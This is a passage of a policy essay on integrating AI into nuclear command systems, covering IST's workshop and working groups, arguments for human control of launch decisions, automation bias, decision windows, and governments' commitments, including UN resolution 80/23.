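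She also found official positions shifting in both countries. China joined the United States in 2024 in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but its November 2025 white paper on arms control referred only to "relevant weapons systems". The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan put competitiveness ahead of regulation, and the United States published no nuclear posture review that year. These shifts make the fourth scenario, in which these two powers are the cautious ones, look rather optimistic.

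Saalman is somewhat more hopeful than Mishra about secrecy. She argues that technical and industry reports reveal a fair amount about what AI does in each country's equipment, even where governments say little about policy, and that this could give governments something specific to discuss. That is useful, but a rival who knows that a radar uses AI still doesn't know how much weight commanders give to its output, or how they tested the system.

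The largest gap in the evidence concerns Russia. Saalman's survey covers China, India and the United States, but not Russia. SIPRI's summary of its 2026 yearbook describes new Russian missiles, growing secrecy among the nuclear powers and a lack of direct communication between some of them. It does not discuss AI in command systems, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the scenario in which Russia adopts AI recklessly.

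Several states are adopting AI at once, and Chinese researchers study American systems closely. This is consistent with a race, but it does not prove a race to the bottom. Showing that standards are falling would require evidence that a government cut its testing because of a rival, and Saalman reports no such case.

### Three lessons and a second phase

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (December 2025) set out three lessons from the workshop. The first was that strategic stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions. This may well be true, but the workshop is weak evidence for it, because the two stable scenarios were written with human control and at least some transparency already in place.

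The second lesson was that "real-world experimentation" is urgently needed, by which IST meant war games built around AI in nuclear command. Organisers could give officers a decision-support tool, plant an error in its advice and measure how often the officers caught it as the time limit got shorter. That would also test whether the distrust Wehsener and colleagues observed persists under pressure.

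The third and most concrete lesson was that no existing framework credibly covers the certification and verification of AI in military systems, let alone in nuclear command. Certification normally means a responsible authority approves a system for use. Verification can mean an engineer checking that the system meets its specification, or one state checking that another is keeping an agreement. IST did not say which kind of verification it meant. The second is much harder because it requires some access to a rival's secrets.

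The same announcement opened a second phase, funded, like the workshop, by Longview Philanthropy. An executive committee oversees four working groups, on competition between states, global perspectives, technical development, and norms and governance. IST wants the groups to help establish norms, codes of conduct, and standards for testing and evaluation, and to keep nuclear operators in the loop. The intended audience includes the Pentagon, the governments of nuclear-armed states and AI companies.

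According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026), the committee includes Kehler as well as a serving Pentagon official, an executive at the defence contractor Leidos and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about advanced AI. The group on global perspectives has specialists on China, India, Pakistan and Russia. The committee first met online in November 2025, and 83 people attended a plenary session in Washington in May 2026.

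The groups have published little so far. IST promised final recommendations by late 2026, but none appears to be public as of early December. Cortino and Murphy's May 2026 primer gives background on the American system rather than reporting the working groups' findings. In September, Cortino (2026) reported in *IST at STRATCOM* that the institute's team had discussed "emerging findings" at a STRATCOM symposium that summer.

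It is also unclear who runs the project day to day. Reiner said in December 2025 that Mishra would lead the initiative, but the author note in the May 2026 primer names Brandon Cortino as its leader. Mishra's Institute for Security and Technology biography still lists her as leading work on AI and nuclear weapons. Judging by their titles, the most likely explanation is that she oversees the work as director of nuclear policy while Cortino manages the project.

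### Proposals for tests and standards

Wehsener and colleagues had already proposed four kinds of confidence-building measure in 2023: promises to limit certain uses of AI, shared safety standards, training for officials, and better crisis communications. They thought a full arms control treaty faced considerable obstacles, partly because states were unsure what they would gain or lose. States were also unsure whether rules should cover the technology itself or its uses. Rules about use seem more practical, since the same model can both summarise maintenance reports and rank nuclear targets.

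States could agree on a procedure for testing warning software without having to exchange their results. For example, each could promise to test the software on jammed and falsified sensor data, repeat the tests after any retraining, and keep the two confirming sensors from relying on the same model. Outsiders could not check that a state had kept these promises, but an agreed procedure would still give its engineers a reason to resist pressure to hurry.

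The prospects for agreement are mixed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. But *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that AI in the nuclear domain may offer more room for cooperation than other nuclear or AI issues. The centre has started a project to find measures that China, the United States and the other nuclear powers might accept.

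Other proposals don't depend on an agreement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* calls for a framework within the US government. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls on every nuclear-armed state to carry out a fail-safe review that takes AI into account. In such a review, a state examines its own systems for ways they could fail. In the model above, a review that exposed serious faults would raise a government's estimate of *c* and strengthen its reasons to wait. It would lower a rival's estimate of *p* only if the government told the rival about it.

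## The case for human control of launch decisions

Nearly everyone who writes about AI and nuclear weapons agrees that a person should decide whether to use them. They agree less on why, or on what that person must be able to do for the rule to be worth anything. Mishra did not set out a formal argument in her interview with the Institute for Security and Technology, but her remarks, the two primers and the institute's stated aims supply most of one:

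1. AI in nuclear command will sometimes be wrong, and nobody can rule out an error in a crisis. Mishra comes close to this when she warns that AI could misread signs of an attack. The primer she wrote with Reiner adds that engineers cannot yet build AI that reliably withstands deception.
2. The cost of an error has no practical limit. Mishra speaks of "catastrophic risks" and says humanity cannot afford to gamble with these systems. "No limit" goes a little further than she does.
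3. No accepted method can certify that such a system is safe enough. Mishra's own claim is narrower, that the United States, China and Russia have no agreed standards for testing the algorithms. The broader claim comes from the Institute for Security and Technology.
4. A person who can refuse is a better final safeguard than a machine. The argument needs this premise, but Mishra does not state it.
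5. Therefore a person must decide. Mishra does not say this outright in the interview. The institute comes closest, with its aim of keeping nuclear operators "in-the-loop".

The argument depends most on its fourth premise. Without it, the other three count against people as much as machines, since presidents also make mistakes, the results would be just as terrible, and nobody certifies a president's judgement. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast, the host Jordan Schneider said he would always choose a driverless Waymo over an average human driver, and he expected AI to do much intelligence and targeting work better than people within five or ten years. The case for human control therefore needs a reason to treat the launch decision differently.

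Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the US National Security Council, replied that using nuclear weapons is a political decision. A president has to judge how governments and populations on both sides will react, and an accuracy score can't settle that question. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, argued that leaving the decision with the president means a few very stressful minutes, but taking it away adds substantial risk for minimal benefit.

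McGuire's argument is the stronger one because it would still hold if AI became good at politics. It requires only that people and machines make partly different mistakes, not that people be wiser. Suppose that software wrongly reports an attack in one crisis out of 1,000, and that a president would wrongly act on one such report in 20. Software acting alone would start a war by mistake in one crisis out of 1,000, compared with one in 20,000 if the president decides. The drawback is that a president might also hesitate when the attack is real, but a country with submarines that can survive a first strike can tolerate some hesitation.

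The best-known example of a person catching such a mistake comes from 1983, when the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly by using knowledge about war that the satellite data did not contain. He expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles than the handful reported.

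### Automation bias

The calculation above depends on the president doubting the software often enough. If he accepted nine in ten false reports instead of one in 20, the chance of a mistaken war would rise from one in 20,000 to about one in 1,100. The government could still truthfully say that a person was making every decision.

Automation bias would push the figure in that direction. The most relevant experiment is probably Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from either a human or an AI system, and compared how much people with different levels of AI knowledge relied on the advice. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

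If that pattern holds for officers, a short introductory course could make things worse by leading sceptics to trust AI. But the participants were members of the public and nothing depended on their answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a trained officer, or a president, would accept a false missile warning. Its result is also in some tension with the tabletop exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran, in which players trusted human advice more. Together, the results suggest that trust in machines varies a good deal with the person and the task.

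A false alarm in November 1979 shows why a doubtful officer also needs a separate source of information to check. Someone loaded a training tape into an operational US warning computer, which then displayed a large Soviet attack. Lin (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Texas National Security Review) that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains everything a real attack would. That is right if the AI receives only the data on the tape. In 1979, officers contacted the warning sites directly and learned that the sensors had detected nothing. Software with its own connection to those sensors might also have detected the mismatch, so the separate source of information mattered at least as much as the human being.

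### How many minutes there are

An intercontinental missile takes under 30 minutes to reach the United States. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional "decision window" at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, but that includes verifying the attack, so the president has less time to choose a response. For example, if a missile flies for 30 minutes, officers need 10 to detect and assess it, and the forces need 8 to receive the order and launch, then the president has 12 minutes to deliberate.

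AI could give the president more time to decide. If it halved the time for assessment in this example, the president would have 17 minutes instead of 12. Vaddi makes this argument on ChinaTalk. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) also accept, in the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, that faster processing could give leaders more time.

The president may not get the saved minutes, though. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, warns that faster processing allows a higher tempo of operations, which could weaken human oversight. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a US group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons. Once staff can produce a list of options in one minute, a leader who takes ten may look indecisive, and planners may build the shorter time into their procedures.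 An adversary who expects a faster response may also hurry.

New weapons could take away more time than AI saves. According to AI Frontiers, hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre towards their targets and evade sensors, cut the window to less than ten minutes. That claim needs qualifying, because infrared satellites should still see the launch of the rockets that carry these weapons. Ground radars, however, would detect the weapon much later than they would a ballistic missile, and until then nobody would know exactly where it was going. If radar confirmation came with eight minutes left, the president in the example above would have no time to deliberate after it. He would have to act on the satellite warning alone or accept that some missiles might be destroyed in their silos.

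Much of this pressure comes from policy. A president has to hurry only if he intends to launch before the enemy's missiles land. Lin points out that a country without vulnerable silo-based missiles would not need to launch on warning, and Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to give up postures that rely on prompt retaliation. Either change would probably give a president more time than any software could. Su and colleagues, however, find that states are holding to these postures more firmly.

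AI could give leaders better warning of an attack, but it might also make it more dangerous for them to wait one out. A president can wait because submarines will survive the attack, and McGuire said he was "profoundly worried" that better detection would expose them, perhaps within five to ten years. Vaddi did not think this was close.

### A person who sees only what the software shows

Lin imagines a chain of command with no people in it except the leader at the end. Software processes the satellite and radar data, assesses the threat and delivers a high-confidence recommendation. This would satisfy a rule requiring a human in the loop, but the leader would have only the software's recommendation on which to base a decision.

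Kimball concludes that the rule is necessary but "clearly insufficient". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation, is more tentative. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) report a concern among the organisation's scientific advisers that the rule "may be" insufficient, because new technology can make the information that people depend on less reliable. Their study draws on interviews with 32 experts and does not claim a consensus.

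Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, takes the objection further in the Arms Control Association's journal. He is most concerned about AI outside nuclear command, in intelligence tools and conventional sensors, because leaders may not know that it has influenced their understanding of events. Rules about the launch decision would not cover an analyst who used a language model to summarise reports, even if the analyst's assessment then fed into a nuclear briefing that left out any mention of the model.

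Shanahan also wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. This is hard to reconcile with Mishra's statement two months earlier that AI had long been part of such systems. They may be using "AI" and "nuclear command" differently, but their disagreement shows how little information is public. In March 2026 General Cotton's successor at STRATCOM, Richard Correll, told a House committee that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. This suggests that adoption has increased since 2025, although the mission covers more than the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders.

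The best reply is to extend the rule of human control to the information behind the decision. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Kimball proposes keeping AI-assisted warning software physically disconnected from launch authority and not using AI to select nuclear targets. A command could also give officers a way to get raw sensor readings without going through the model, as the telephone did in 1979. Disclosure is the weakest of these measures in a fast crisis. A president who has six minutes and learns that a model produced the warning has reason to worry, but he needs a separate source of information to test it.

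### Would a leader ever hand over the decision?

AI Frontiers argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons is a distraction. It says no leader would give up the most important decision of their life, and that the Biden–Xi statement was easy to agree on because neither man would ever have considered delegating the decision. Armed forces also have little use for AI in this role, since they mostly aim nuclear weapons at large targets chosen in advance. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions.

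The procurement evidence is useful but limited, because a military is unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear projects. The political argument is more persuasive for a leader who is alive and in contact with his forces than for one who fears that a first strike will kill him. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation in that case, although most published accounts say that a small crew would still have to take the final step to launch. According to McGuire, Moscow built it because it did not trust its own people to use the weapons. A leader who would never share the decision while alive may still want a system that can carry it out after his death.

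McGuire contrasts this with the United States, which trains its crews to obey a presidential order and is confident that they will. That confidence is a good reason not to automate the chain of command. The training also means that officers below the president check whether an order is genuine, but would not normally ask whether it is wise. The president and his few advisers therefore provide almost all of the protection against a genuine but mistaken order.

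AI Frontiers adds that leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. Automation bias can occur without this, because the software helps to form that judgement by determining what they see first. The article itself notes that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas that reach them. It also accepts that AI makes nuclear war more likely through arms racing, miscalculation and shorter decision times, which is close to Mishra's view. The main difference is that AI Frontiers would prioritise limits on hypersonic weapons over what it calls symbolic measures against AI launch.

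### The argument for using more AI

McGuire called "no AI in NC3" a "profoundly wrong" reading of the human-control principle. He thinks AI belongs throughout the system, especially in early warning, and that only the decision to use nuclear weapons has to stay with a person. He is firm about this only for the first use. Once a nuclear war has begun, he expects leaders to delegate decisions, possibly some of them to AI.

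Peters (2026), who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, makes a more specific proposal in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. He would have AI forecast how an adversary might respond to an American strike. In his invented example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. The model estimates a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this forecast as one input among several, and humans would still make the decision. Peters writes that it is "irresponsible" not to use AI if it can predict such reactions better than humans.

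Checking a 10% forecast takes many similar cases, and no nuclear-armed state has ever answered a conventional attack with a nuclear strike. Developers could test a model on past conventional crises, but they would not know whether its accuracy carried over to nuclear decisions. Peters could fairly reply that human forecasts have the same defect. That is a reason to let a model suggest reactions that planners have overlooked, but not to put a percentage beside each one, because a tired commander may mistake "2%" for a measurement.

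Lin offers a better way to sort these proposals. He considers a use of AI less risky if mistakes would do little harm, if a similar commercial product exists, if people have time to review the output, if they can check it against known facts, if the rest of the system works without it, and if they can contain a failure. Predicting when a missile part will wear out does well on most of these tests. Forecasting a Chinese leader's intentions in a crisis does badly on at least two, because a mistake could do great harm and the forecast is hard to check against known facts. Lin also sees uses that would strengthen human control, such as recognising authorised staff by the way they walk, or searching the records of people who handle nuclear weapons for warning signs that a human would then review.

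### What the official terms mean

A system waits for approval from a human "in the loop" but not from one "on the loop". "Meaningful human control" sets a higher standard than either, because a person can approve an action without any real chance to refuse it. Lin notes that even "the loop" is unclear. It plainly includes the launch decision, but it may or may not include assessing a warning or recommending targets.

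The fullest official discussion of human control concerns conventional autonomous weapons. Su and colleagues summarise a 2024 UN report in which states said human operators need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and the ability to exercise judgement, limit the targets and the area, change the mission, and interrupt or switch off the system. Most of this could apply to nuclear command, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so any interruption has to come before launch.

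States disagree even about these standards. Russia rejects attempts to define "meaningful" control or to specify degrees of human involvement, while Britain says involvement should vary with the circumstances.

### What governments have committed to

The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Cotton's 2025 testimony used the same wording. It also covers warning and advice, so it goes further than McGuire asks. The United States repeated the commitment in its report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. None of the three countries has published a list of the actions it considers critical.

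On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Vaddi, who was in government at the time, described this as the same sentence appearing in both countries' accounts of a meeting, rather than an agreement. The sentence leaves out the systems that inform the decision, does not define control and gives neither country a way to check on the other.

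Russia told the same 2026 conference that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. That is more explicit than any Russian statement Su and colleagues had found a year earlier, though humans could have a decisive role without having the only one. In 2024 the commander of Russia's missile forces had said only that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical".

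Congress wrote a version of the principle into American law in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, declaring that AI must not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. Vaddi thinks this goes beyond the earlier statements, because it could require human action at each stage of execution, including by a commander in the field. But Congress did not say what counts as a positive action. An officer who studies the evidence and one who just clicks "confirm" would both seem to qualify. The phrase also concerns what happens after the president decides, so it does little about the information he receives beforehand.

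The widest vote for human control came on 1 December 2025, when the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions. Member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. They also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate" decisions on nuclear use. The committee vote on 6 November was 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

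Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, the other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. On the same day, a broader resolution on military AI, which set up informal talks in Geneva, passed by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions, and France and Britain did not oppose it.

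The United States, Britain and France had already pledged human control of launch decisions when they voted against resolution 80/23, and the resolution's preamble quotes their words. Their votes therefore do not show that they want machines to launch nuclear weapons. They may have objected to the references to eliminating nuclear weapons, or to a demand that covers the whole command system. Su and colleagues report that officials from some non-nuclear states, by contrast, feared that endorsing human control would seem to legitimise nuclear use as long as a human ordered it. Their doubts led Washington to drop the language on human control from its 2023 declaration on military AI.

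The Assembly did not define "control" or "oversight", and it let states choose whether to report on their own policies. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) argues that these states should have to report regularly on the AI tools in their nuclear operations and that independent auditors should check what they do. He also wants technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block any AI-enabled action leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak would be easier to define than meaningful control, because engineers could test whether it blocks a command, but it would not stop a president from giving a valid order based on a false warning.
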